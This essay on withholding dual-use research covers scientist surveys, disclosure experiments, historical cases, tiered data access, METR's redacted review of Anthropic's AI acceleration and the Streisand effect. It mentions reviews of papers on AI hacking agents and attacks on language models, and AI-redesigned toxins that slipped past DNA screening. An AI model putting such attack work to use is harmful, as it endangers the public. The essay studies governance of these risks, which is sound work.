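These cases are public only because the scientists chose to talk about them years later. A history based on public disputes leaves out most similar cases, so it probably makes scientists look less willing to withhold results than they are. It is harder to say whether withholding the results did any good, because a method for catching bioterrorists is of little use if the right investigators never hear of it.

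Franz's colleagues worked for the army, where a career probably depends less on publishing than at a university. The survey offers some support for this explanation. About 21% of government scientists and 19% of those in industry had made a change, compared with 12% of academics. But scientists in government and industry were also about twice as likely to consider their work dual-use, so they had more reason to change it.

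Scientists who are willing to hold back their own work may also oppose a rule requiring it. In the survey, 87% of respondents thought that lead researchers should make the first assessment of their own work, but only 21% favored restrictions on publishing dual-use findings. Authors who assess their own work may not notice a hazard. Of the 82 respondents who said their research fell into one of the NSABB's seven categories of worrying experiments, 30% did not consider it dual-use. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* cites many studies that found little awareness of misuse among practicing scientists. Some authors may therefore need information more than persuasion.

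### What AI researchers say and what they release

In September and October 2019, while OpenAI was still holding back the full GPT-2, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers they contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions. Fifty-nine percent favored "pre-publication review" for work that might do harm, though only 20% did so strongly.

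This is weaker support than it sounds, because the survey defined the review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, and a laboratory could hold that discussion and still publish everything. A second question is more useful for planning a request. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought the same of the trained model. An author who withholds a model will therefore meet less disapproval from colleagues than one who withholds a description of the methods behind it. These answers are seven years old, and no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the questions.

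Happe and Cito, in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, reviewed 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 about AI agents that break into computer systems, usually to test defenses. Half the papers came with code or included the prompts that direct the agent. Of the other 27, only four gave security as a reason for withholding code or said that they limited access to it. The remaining 23 did not mention whether the code was available. Their authors may have withheld it out of caution, because they had commercial plans, or because the code was untidy.

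Recognizing the danger did not seem to make authors withhold more. Of the 31 papers that mentioned possible misuse, 19 (61%) released code or prompts, compared with eight of the 23 (35%) that did not mention it. The gap could be due to chance in a sample this small, and authors who release an attack tool have more reason to discuss its risks. But the result doesn't support the hope that authors will withhold more if a journal or conference requires them to write a paragraph on misuse.

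Security researchers can also face criticism for withholding code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a review of work on attacking language models, found that 36% of the papers in its sample had no usable public code. It criticizes this because defenders then have to rebuild the attack before they can protect against it.

Computer security researchers readily accept a short delay. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, read all 1,154 papers from four leading security conferences in 2024 and found that 257 mentioned disclosing flaws, usually to the people affected. Most of the papers reported no specific flaw, so the disclosure rate among those that did is probably higher than these figures suggest. Under coordinated disclosure, an author only has to wait for a fix before publishing. Sri Ramulu and colleagues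 note, however, that their sample could not include work that researchers chose not to publish for ethical reasons.

### Experiments on website owners

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a related kind of request, asking website owners to fix a security or privacy problem. They contact some of the owners, vary the message at random and count how many fix the problem. Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*) studied 1,359 website operators in Germany who were accidentally exposing files or technical information. Within a month, 48.9% of those who got a message had fixed everything, compared with 4.3% of those who got none.

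For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) wrote to the owners of 4,754 German sites that used Google's visitor-tracking service without a legally required privacy setting. By the end of the study, 56.6% of the owners they had notified had complied, compared with 9.2% of those they had not. The messages came from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group, and they described the problem as a matter of privacy, a breach of the law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. The table gives this experiment's results from before the reminders.

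| What varied | Share who fixed the problem | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Letter or email | 59.0% or 40.0% | Maass and colleagues (2021) |
| Letter without or with a description of a possible attack | 64.3% or 51.9% | Maass and colleagues (2021) |
| Email without or with the same description | 39.3% or 40.4% | Maass and colleagues (2021) |
| Law group or computer science group as sender | 45.0% or 38.6% | Maass and colleagues (2020) |
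| Message about privacy, the law, or the law and fines | 30.4%, 43.4% or 49.9% | Maass and colleagues (2020) |

Simply telling people about the problem made the biggest difference. In an earlier American experiment, Vasek and Moore (*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, 2012) found that 32% of sites spreading malicious software were clean within a day of a detailed notice, compared with 13% of sites that got no notice.

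*Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes an experiment in which an individual, a university and a well-known security organization reported infected websites. Detailed reports increased cleanup, but there was no evidence that a more reputable sender made a difference. *Best Practices for Notification Studies for Security and Privacy Issues* (2021) reviews several such experiments. One found that the sender had a considerable effect, while others found only a small one.

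Letters that described an attack were less successful, which is surprising because other studies had found that fuller messages work better. Maass and colleagues could not explain the drop. Owners may have suspected a scam, or looked up the problem and decided it was minor. The drop occurred for only one type of flaw, and the samples for the others were too small to be conclusive. Still, a vivid account of a disaster may not help persuade an author, and it can also show readers how to misuse the paper.

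These percentages are a poor guide to how many authors would agree to withhold a result. Website owners who change a setting protect their own site or avoid a fine, and usually give up nothing, while an author who withholds a result protects strangers and may lose credit, time or a job offer. The owner can also confirm the problem in minutes, whereas an author often has to judge a forecast about what someone unknown might do. Many owners probably never read the message, but an author would almost certainly read a personal message from a colleague, whatever form it took. The form mattered less among the 305 recipients in the 2018 experiment who replied or used the researchers' online checking tool. In that group, 90.3% of those sent letters and 85.3% of those sent emails fixed the problem, so the advantage of a letter shrank from 19 points to five, though these were the most willing recipients.

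### Five explanations and nine cases

Actual past requests bear more directly on the question but are much less controlled as evidence. In the table, "publicity" means that people outside the authors' circle had already heard about the result or the plan to release it.

| Case | Who asked | Before or after publicity | What they offered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joliot, fission, 1939 | Refugee physicists abroad | After his first paper | Dated submissions and shared manuscripts | He refused |
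| Fermi, graphite, 1940 | Szilard, then Pegram | Before | Nothing known | He rejected Szilard's request but kept the secret for Pegram |
| American fission papers, 1940 | Breit's committee, through journals | Mostly before | Original dates and later publication | Authors and editors agreed |
| Merkle's encryption paper, 1989 | NSA, through Xerox | Before, but reviewers had copies | Nothing known | Xerox agreed, and an outsider posted the paper |
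| Milk supply, 2005 | Health department, through the journal | After journalists had copies | A meeting | Printed unchanged after four weeks |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011 | NSABB, through the health department | After a conference talk | A system for sharing the details | Nobody built the system, and journals printed everything |
| Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Nobody; the authors proposed it | Before | The journal let them publish without the sequence | Sequence withheld |
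| Leahy's GPT-2 copy, 2019 | OpenAI, then Shlegeris | After he announced his plan | A hearing and help with testing | He withheld it |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Companies told officials, who reportedly asked for a pause | Before | Nothing known | Companies withheld the details |

Protecting authors' credit seems to make them more likely to agree, but it was not enough by itself for Joliot, who was also concerned about funding for nuclear power.

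It is hard to tell from these cases whether a specific, time-limited request works better, because hardly any of the requests had an end date. The NSABB was very specific about what it wanted to cut from the bird flu papers, and it still failed. The best evidence for a deadline comes from cases outside the table. Security researchers routinely wait for a fix before publishing, and the leading flu scientists agreed to a 60-day pause in their experiments. But the flu scientists were under heavy public pressure at the time, and their pause lasted a year, so authors who remember it may not believe another request for 60 days.

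Fermi's case comes closest to an experiment on who should ask, because two people made the same request and only Pegram succeeded. But Pegram was a senior figure at Fermi's university, so authority may have mattered as much as trust. Leahy's case separates trust from authority better, since Shlegeris had no power over him. But Shlegeris also made a different argument from OpenAI's, which may have been what persuaded Leahy. Expert standing was not enough to get the NSABB the cuts its members first unanimously requested.

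The contrast between Joliot and Breit's committee suggests that binding rivals to the same terms matters most when researchers are racing for a discovery. Leahy, who wasn't in such a race, agreed even though nobody had bound his rivals. The two bird flu teams got the same request at the same time, but it still failed.

The best explanation is that authors hold back when they can check the reasons for themselves. The California researchers had tested the botulinum toxin, and the AI companies had found the encryption weaknesses. Garner and the army scientists likewise saw the danger in their own results. By contrast, a false news report misled Joliot, and Wein never saw the government's data on milk. Xerox is the clear exception. Authors can also check and get the wrong answer, as the California researchers did.

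Nine cases are too few to separate five explanations that often occur together. Timing also complicates the comparison, because requests made before publicity required authors to give up less and were more likely to achieve something. Cases in which an author quietly agreed to a colleague's request are probably missing from the table.

### When a request becomes pressure

Xerox had government contracts to protect, which may be why it needed no convincing. A request becomes pressure when refusing it would mean losing something the requester controls, such as a grant, a job or permission to sell a product. The requester doesn't have to mention the loss if the author can imagine it.

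Funders can put pressure on authors whenever they comment on a paper. Malakoff reports that under rules NIH announced in August 2013, researchers with dual-use projects had to plan how they would share sensitive results and show the agency their manuscripts at least ten days before submitting them. The agency may have had no legal power to block a paper, but a scientist who hopes to renew a grant may treat a program officer's suggestion as an instruction. The National Academies mention a team that withdrew a proposal to NIH after the reviewers raised dual-use concerns. The reviewers may have persuaded the team, or the team may have decided it would not get the money.

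Threats increase compliance, at least among website owners. In an experiment by Maass and colleagues (2020), mentioning fines raised compliance by 6.5 percentage points over mentioning only the law. A mistake in the experiment suggests that threats work less well as a second step. The researchers accidentally sent a reminder about fines to everyone who had ignored a letter from the law group. After the reminder, 45.3% of owners whose first letter had also mentioned fines complied, compared with 31.5% of those whose first letter had mentioned only the law and 29.6% of those whose first letter had been about privacy. There was no proper comparison group, and some owners may have recognized the letterhead and stopped reading.

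People under pressure may also give up more than anyone wanted. Websites that fear copyright liability, for example, have taken down material they had every right to show. In a small survey about the rules on restricted pathogens, all 28 scientists who responded had dropped at least one project and had ended or changed an international collaboration. The larger AAAS survey found a milder effect, with 24% of those who had ever worked with such pathogens reporting some change because of dual-use worries. The two surveys asked different questions, and the 28 may have been the scientists with the most to complain about. But a vague official warning that led a laboratory to abandon work on a vaccine would do more harm than a request to cut one table.

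Colleagues can also pressure authors through their reputations. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call for Self-Restraint in Disclosure of Sensitive Information* describes a 2011 proposal by the analyst Dallas Boyd that citizens and scientists voluntarily limit what they publish and stigmatize those who are reckless. Boyd admitted that the greatest obstacle was uncertainty about whether a given disclosure does any harm. This uncertainty is also the best objection to shaming, which would punish people who had weighed the risk honestly and reached a different conclusion. The Federation adds that most people who would listen to such an appeal have probably accepted it already.

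Pressure affects junior authors most, such as the two students whom Stanford could not promise to defend in 1977. A professor may lose little by delaying a paper, but a student on the same paper may need it to graduate or find a job. Anyone who asks for a delay should find out who else depends on the paper. Offering to write to a student's future employers might help more than reassuring the professor.

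A funder or employer can reduce the pressure on an author by having someone without power over the author make the request, and by stating in writing that a refusal will not affect grants or jobs. If it does intend to use its power, a formal decision is fairer than a hint, because an author who quietly drops a paper after a worrying phone call has no decision to appeal. Davida and Nicolai could protest against the secrecy orders they received.

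## Can the details go to some readers and not to others?

Authors can publish a finding and give the sensitive details only to approved readers, but someone has to keep choosing those readers for years. Nobody was ready to do that for the bird flu papers in 2012, so the journals printed everything. In 2025 a nonprofit took on the job for a single paper about AI and DNA. The paper's approach came from computer security, where people often share a dangerous detail with one reader before everyone else. Researchers have since proposed similar systems for large datasets and AI models.

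### How it works in software

Under coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker privately how to reproduce it. The two agree on a publication date, and the maker writes a patch. When the patch is ready, they announce the flaw so that users know to install the patch. If several products share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT can warn all the makers at once.

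The deadline matters because a flaw that nobody knows about does the maker no harm, and the maker's programmers have other work to do. A deadline lets the finder threaten to publish the flaw. If the maker misses it, the finder can either extend it, which makes the next deadline less believable, or publish a flaw that users can't yet repair.

A longer deadline also gives other people more time to find the same flaw. At the 2017 rate of rediscovery for Google's Chrome browser, the chance that someone else finds it is about 19% within 90 days and 34% within 180. Rediscovery is much more likely for the Linux maintainers who now get duplicate reports within days, so a deadline that was reasonable for Chrome in 2017 could be far too long for them. The patch can show attackers where the flaw was, so people who install it late are in more danger after its release than before.

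Unlike a dangerous virus, software has a maker who can patch it. Biologists rely partly on software for protection, and in 2023 researchers found a flaw in some of it.

### A flaw in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested the sequence comparison with his colleague Bruce Wittmann and David Baker of the University of Washington. They used AI tools to redesign a known toxin, and the screening at four companies missed nearly all of the new versions. Nobody made the proteins, so the number that would be toxic is unknown.

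The three had prepared the work for a workshop in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, attended with a copy of their paper. In The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, Horvitz recalls McKelvey telling him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

McKelvey was in a better position than most officials who have asked for restraint. Only a small group at the workshop knew about the result, and the authors had seen the danger for themselves. Waiting was also useful, because the screening companies could repair their software in the meantime.

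In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says his team worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers to test the screening programs and distribute patches. They followed computer security practice and delayed publication until most companies had adopted the patches. According to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, the patched software still missed a small fraction of the redesigned sequences.

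If flaws in DNA screening were rediscovered as often as flaws in Chrome, there would have been about an even chance of someone else finding this one during the ten months it was kept secret. The real chance was probably lower, because far fewer people test DNA screening than test browsers, but the team couldn't have known that nobody else was looking.

After the repair, the authors had to decide how much to publish. They spent weeks consulting government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted everything published so that researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted to leave out whatever might help an attacker. *Science* rejected the first version because it left out too much for readers to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, and pointed out that the authors were trying to prevent the wrong people from replicating it.

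Both sides were being reasonable. Journal editors have insisted since their 2003 statement that papers contain enough detail for others to repeat the work, but here the same details would have helped an attacker as much as a scientist. *Science* accepted the paper once the authors found a way to give the details to scientists and not to attackers. The paper appeared on October 2, 2025, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, took charge of the sensitive data and code. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to handle an information hazard.

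A few years earlier, another team had used AI to design molecules that looked highly toxic. According to WBHM, the team published a warning but withheld the structures. This was simpler than setting up an access system, but other scientists could not easily check the warning.

### What IBBIS does with a request

A researcher who wants the details has to tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. The committee can notice that a project makes no sense, which nobody could learn from checking an email address, but experts have to keep reading applications long after the paper is published.

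The material comes in tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Someone who only wants to check a calculation may not need the software, so an approved reader who proves careless or dishonest may not be able to leak everything.

Before receiving the details, the reader signs an agreement written for that case, which includes a promise not to disclose them. This should make an honest scientist more careful, but it would do little to stop someone planning an attack, who would presumably sign anything. The system relies on the committee to stop that person.

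The rules also allow IBBIS to declassify material once the risk has subsided. In software, secrecy should usually end once a patch is in place. Here the patches were already in place when the paper came out, but the authors still thought some details were too dangerous to publish. Microsoft's account gives no date or criteria for releasing them. Without either, the restriction could easily outlast its purpose, because nobody gets blamed for keeping a file restricted.

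Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay permanently for storing the material and reviewing requests, and if IBBIS ever closes, another trusted organization is to take over. Horvitz modeled the endowment on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford. This arrangement solves a problem that the planners of the bird flu system never reached. But it also means the authors' employer funded the body that decides who may check the authors' work. A permanent endowment is better in this respect than a yearly grant, which Microsoft could threaten to stop.

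Few authors work for a company that can endow a nonprofit, so the arrangement is hard to copy. It is also hard to judge from outside, because Microsoft's account includes no figures for how many people have asked for the details or how many IBBIS has approved. If IBBIS published those numbers each year, along with the typical wait, other journals could see whether the system gives scientists access or mainly keeps them out.

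Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that his reaction was favorable, although he worried about undiscovered weaknesses. He also said that making some of the proteins would be an important check on whether the threat was real, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Approved readers can repeat the computer work, but they can't easily find out how dangerous the designs are.

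### When the most cautious reviewer decides

Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, worked with Microsoft on the pilot stage of the project. The two companies published their earlier report on the pilot only after a long review of what it might reveal. James Diggans, who is in charge of biosecurity at Twist, said at the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the reviewers' opinions had varied widely and seemed to follow each person's tolerance for risk. Those with the least tolerance tended to have "outsized influence," he said, because the authors kept removing information until every reviewer was satisfied.

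A rule like this gives every reviewer a veto, which creates the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Each added expert might wrongly object to a harmless passage, so a more thorough review is also more restrictive, even if no expert is especially cautious.

A majority vote would prevent most of these mistakes, but it could also let through a passage that only one specialist knows to be dangerous. A better rule might let any reviewer temporarily block a passage by giving a specific reason, which the others would then vote on. Diggans asked for something similar, with a shared vocabulary for information hazards and a structured way to defend a judgment.

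Nick Sofroniew described a smoother review at EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes AI models of proteins. The company asked its outside experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks instead of imagined ones, and they agreed with one another fairly easily. Those instructions may explain why they agreed, but could also have discouraged someone from mentioning an unlikely disaster. Diggans doubted that any review could be sure of its answer, since nobody can make the designs in a laboratory and test whether they work as weapons.

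### Sorting data before anyone trains a model on it

IBBIS controls access to the material behind one paper. Two proposals from 2026 would sort whole categories of material by risk, so authors wouldn't have to invent a system for each paper.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five "biosecurity data levels" for information about viruses. They start from the idea that an AI model's abilities depend on its training data. EvolutionaryScale's model ESM3 provides some evidence for this. EvolutionaryScale left millions of viral sequences out of the training data, and the model became worse at some tasks involving viruses. Sofroniew acknowledged that this also made it less useful to people developing vaccines, which is one reason to restrict who gets the data instead of leaving it out for everyone.

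| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, apart from optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Managed access, with records of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species, survive or escape detection | Proof of identity and a hardware key |
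| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of each use, inside a secure computing system |
| 4 | What would make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the closest monitoring |

These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar names. At the upper levels, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment," where the data would stay on secure computers. They would send their programs to the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already work this way with patient records in England and the United States, although not for training large AI models, which would need far more computing power.

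Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules and apply them to privately funded scientists too. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed date. This would avoid late objections like those that caused trouble with the bird flu papers. The proposal covers only newly created data, and they describe their classification levels as hypotheses that need testing.

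Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says a key open question is how much data such a system should cover. Controls limited to human pathogens would affect fewer scientists but might miss data that a model could use. Broader controls would affect many researchers whose work has nothing to do with weapons.

### Who gets the model

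The Nuclear Threat Initiative published the other proposal, which deals with finished AI tools for biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sorts the tools into four levels of risk and distinguishes two ways of sharing them. A developer can hand over the whole model, including its code, training data and weights (the numbers learned in training), or keep the model on its own computers and let people send it requests through an application programming interface (API).

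| Risk of the tool | Who could get the whole model | Who could use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | The same, if they have a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

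The rules for an API are looser because the developer can watch how people use the model and cut off their access. Someone who has downloaded the model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never get it back.

At level 2, the developer would check the user's institution and an email address or phone number. Level 3 adds a video call or an official identity document, and evidence, such as publications, that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, the developer would also look at grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. DNA companies do even more when a customer orders a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, which makes sense because they deliver a physical product.

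OpenAI already goes further than level 4 in limiting who can apply for access. According to its *Life science research special access program*, only select institutions that have service agreements with the company can apply. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still refuse to help with weapons.

The two proposals partly depend on each other. Carter and Butchello point out that a skilled user with enough computing power can rebuild a model from its code and training data, so withholding the weights achieves less if the data is public. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could release more models openly if the most dangerous data were controlled.

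### Leaks, delays and unequal access

Every approved reader could leak the details. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, on purpose or because someone hacks their computer. With ten readers, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10%, with 50 it is 39%, and with 100 it is 63%. The figures are invented, but they show why a system that works for one paper may not work for a database with thousands of users.

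Trusted research environments and APIs reduce this problem because readers never hold the material. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest hidden marks that would identify the source of a leak, limits on how much each user can download, and software that detects unusual behavior. Each adds cost, and some don't work well yet. Hidden marks, for example, may not survive editing.

Bloomfield and colleagues report that the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide. Some scientists have suspected the committees of blocking unpopular lines of research or found their decisions arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would therefore have to meet deadlines, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. Simpler requests can take less time. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form for scientists who want to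 use restricted terms or sequences with its AI models, says that reviews may take up to 30 days.

Even 30 days would be far too long at the start of a pandemic. A blogger at the University of Virginia raised this problem in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. That rule would work well after the first month of a pandemic, but scientists also need to share data in the first days, when nobody yet knows whether the outbreak is significant. The board could avoid the problem by leaving data from a new human disease open until it decides to restrict them.

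Most of the people a committee turns away will probably be honest. Diggans told WBHM that in ten years Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement, and that the number of people trying to misuse DNA "may be very close to zero." Suppose one of every 1,000 applicants is dangerous and a committee wrongly refuses 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 applicants, it will turn away about 50 honest scientists to stop, at best, one attacker. That may be worthwhile if the attacker could start a pandemic, but it would be hard to defend for a lesser danger.

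Carter and Butchello warn that legitimacy checks tend to favor people at rich, established institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, especially in the Global South, so those 50 scientists would not be a random selection. A scientist at a small laboratory may have few publications and no institutional email address, and the reviewers may not have heard of the laboratory. OpenAI's requirement of a service agreement creates a similar barrier.

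Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to judge each case instead of an automated check. This would help the scientist from the small laboratory but bring back some of the arbitrary decisions that NIH's applicants complained about. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer clear, objective rules with little room for local judgment. The two approaches can be combined if rules determine which data is restricted and a person decides who gets it, giving written reasons for each refusal.

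An API can also make access more equal. Many scientists can't use an "open" model because they lack the computers or the programming skills to run it. If the developer runs the model and charges little or nothing, more people can use it than if the developer only posted the files.

Yassif told the National Academies workshop, however, that independent academics and small companies don't have the money to run that service and that government funders would have to help. A successful managed service also does little for an academic career. The University of Virginia blogger, who serves on promotion committees, writes in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that it took years to get such committees to value open-source software, and thinks most of them still wouldn't count a restricted release as a real contribution.

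Two large medical databases show that restricted access can support a lot of research. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, reports that scientists have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 people under a single set of access rules. NIH's *All of Us* program has enrolled more than 750,000 people. Anyone who accepts its terms online can see summary data. To work with individual records, researchers need training, an approved institution and a signed agreement, and they can't download the data.

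These databases protect patients' privacy, so they are only a partial guide. An employee who looks up a neighbor's record does limited harm, whereas one leaked file on a dangerous virus could help an attacker anywhere. The databases also have large budgets and many users. A restricted file behind a single paper may get a handful of requests, so each review costs more and the committee gets little practice.

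Replication is harder even if the system works well. When other laboratories eventually tested the botulinum bacterium, they found that the authors had been wrong about the antitoxins. An error like that will usually take longer to find when fewer people can see the details. Restricting data also achieves little if someone can get equivalent data elsewhere.

### When secrecy also helps the company

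Companies often restrict access for commercial reasons as well as for safety. Carter and Butchello give the example of AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model that predicts protein structures. Anyone can use a version of it through an API, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download the weights. That rule keeps the weights from Google's competitors more reliably than from an academic who would misuse them.

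Anthropic restricted a different kind of information in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data such as computing power and staff numbers. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

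In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public could read that conclusion, but METR wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

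That explanation could fit either an information hazard or a trade secret. If faster AI development is dangerous, helping every other company speed up could be dangerous too. But Anthropic would have the same reason to keep its methods from competitors even if there were no danger. Both motives may be sincere, and outsiders can't tell them apart without seeing what the company removed.

METR had some safeguards against misleading the public. Anthropic could remove anything that was not already public, but METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed material and whether any findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

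A METR study from earlier in the year was less heavily redacted. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four companies had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. The November study covered how quickly a company was advancing, which competitors would presumably find more useful.

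The missing evidence matters more because it was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same data, so readers lose more by relying on METR's summary than they would if the data had pointed clearly in one direction.

Anthropic's own reports show how much a summary can leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report from August. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just under two and said this was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators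 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public wording was consistent with the central estimate but sounded more definite than the private version. Readers learned this because an outside organization, METR, had seen both. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. This public disagreement is good evidence that the arrangement gave METR some independence. But METR will probably want access again, and wanting access gives any evaluator a reason to avoid a serious quarrel.

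Most research on AI safety doesn't get even one outside reader. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten papers on alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system's behavior acceptable to people. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. The sample is small, and Navaie coded the papers alone, but such checks can't be very common.

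### A second reader for the METR evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the missing information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could speed up other developers. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

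Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter of the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a parliamentary committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's argument answers the reason Anthropic gave, because a parliamentary committee does not build AI models. The risk of a leak would be a better objection, since a committee has many members and staff and its usual job is to publish what it learns. Anthropic could reduce that risk by letting one or two experts chosen by the committee read the report at Anthropic's offices without taking a copy, as trusted research environments do with data.

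Anthropic also decided itself what to remove and who could see it, whereas Microsoft let IBBIS decide who got access. A neutral reviewer could check whether each missing passage would help another developer or mainly embarrass the company. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for judging information hazards and four levels of disclosure that also account for commercial secrets. Anthropic could set a date for releasing the evidence, as people who report software flaws do, since its competitors would probably gain much less from it in a year or two.

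## Does trying to suppress research make it better known?

Opponents of withholding a paper often warn that trying to suppress it will make it famous. They may mean that publicity will bring the work more readers, or that it will point the few people who want to misuse research to the paper. Withholding papers can also reveal a secret without any publicity, if an expert notices that papers on a subject have stopped appearing. Counting readers can show whether a paper became better known, but not what an attacker learned or whether anyone noticed that papers had stopped.

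### Where the idea comes from

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued a photographer for $50 million because his online pictures of the California coast included her house. Jansen and Martin (2015), in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire*, report that the photo had six downloads before the lawsuit, two of them by her lawyers. After the press covered the suit, people downloaded it more than 420,000 times within a month.

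The blogger Mike Masnick coined the term "Streisand effect" in January 2005. In Techdirt's *For 10 Years Everyone's Been Using 'The Streisand Effect' Without Paying* (2015), he recalls that he was writing about a beach resort that had ordered a website of urinal photographs to stop using its name. The term now covers all attempts to suppress information that make it more widely known.

People noticed this effect long before the internet. An 1877 note, *Inhibition of Publication and Its Results*, reports that an English book had sold 500 copies before its publishers were indicted and about 125,000 since. The book was almost certainly *Fruits of Philosophy*, a pamphlet on birth control. Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant had republished it to provoke a test case, so they wanted the trial and knew how to use it for publicity.

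Bradshaw (2020), in *Exploring the Streisand Effect*, explains why suppression can backfire. People enjoy a conflict, they assume that information must be valuable if someone wants to hide it, and many resent being told what they can't read. But he thinks a large reaction usually also needs a target who fights back and is good at getting press coverage, because someone who quietly complies rarely becomes a news story.

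### How many more readers?

Researchers have measured the effect mostly for library books and websites. Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Book Bans in American Libraries*, compared the 25 most frequently banned books in American schools and libraries with similar unbanned books. After the bans, library loans of the banned books rose by 12% relative to the others. Loans rose by 11.2% even in states without bans. The whole increase came from books by lesser-known authors, and books that got a lot of attention on Twitter gained more than those that did not.

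However, *Book bans as political action* (2024), by Marcelo Goncalves and colleagues, found that banned books were not especially popular beforehand and that bans did not tend to raise their sales. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Most U.S. Book Bans Target Children’s Literature Featuring Diverse Characters* also reports little effect on state or national interest in the books, measured partly by Google searches. Both studies may be right, because Ananthakrishnan and colleagues chose the books with the most bans and publicity, while the average banned book probably had few bans and little publicity.

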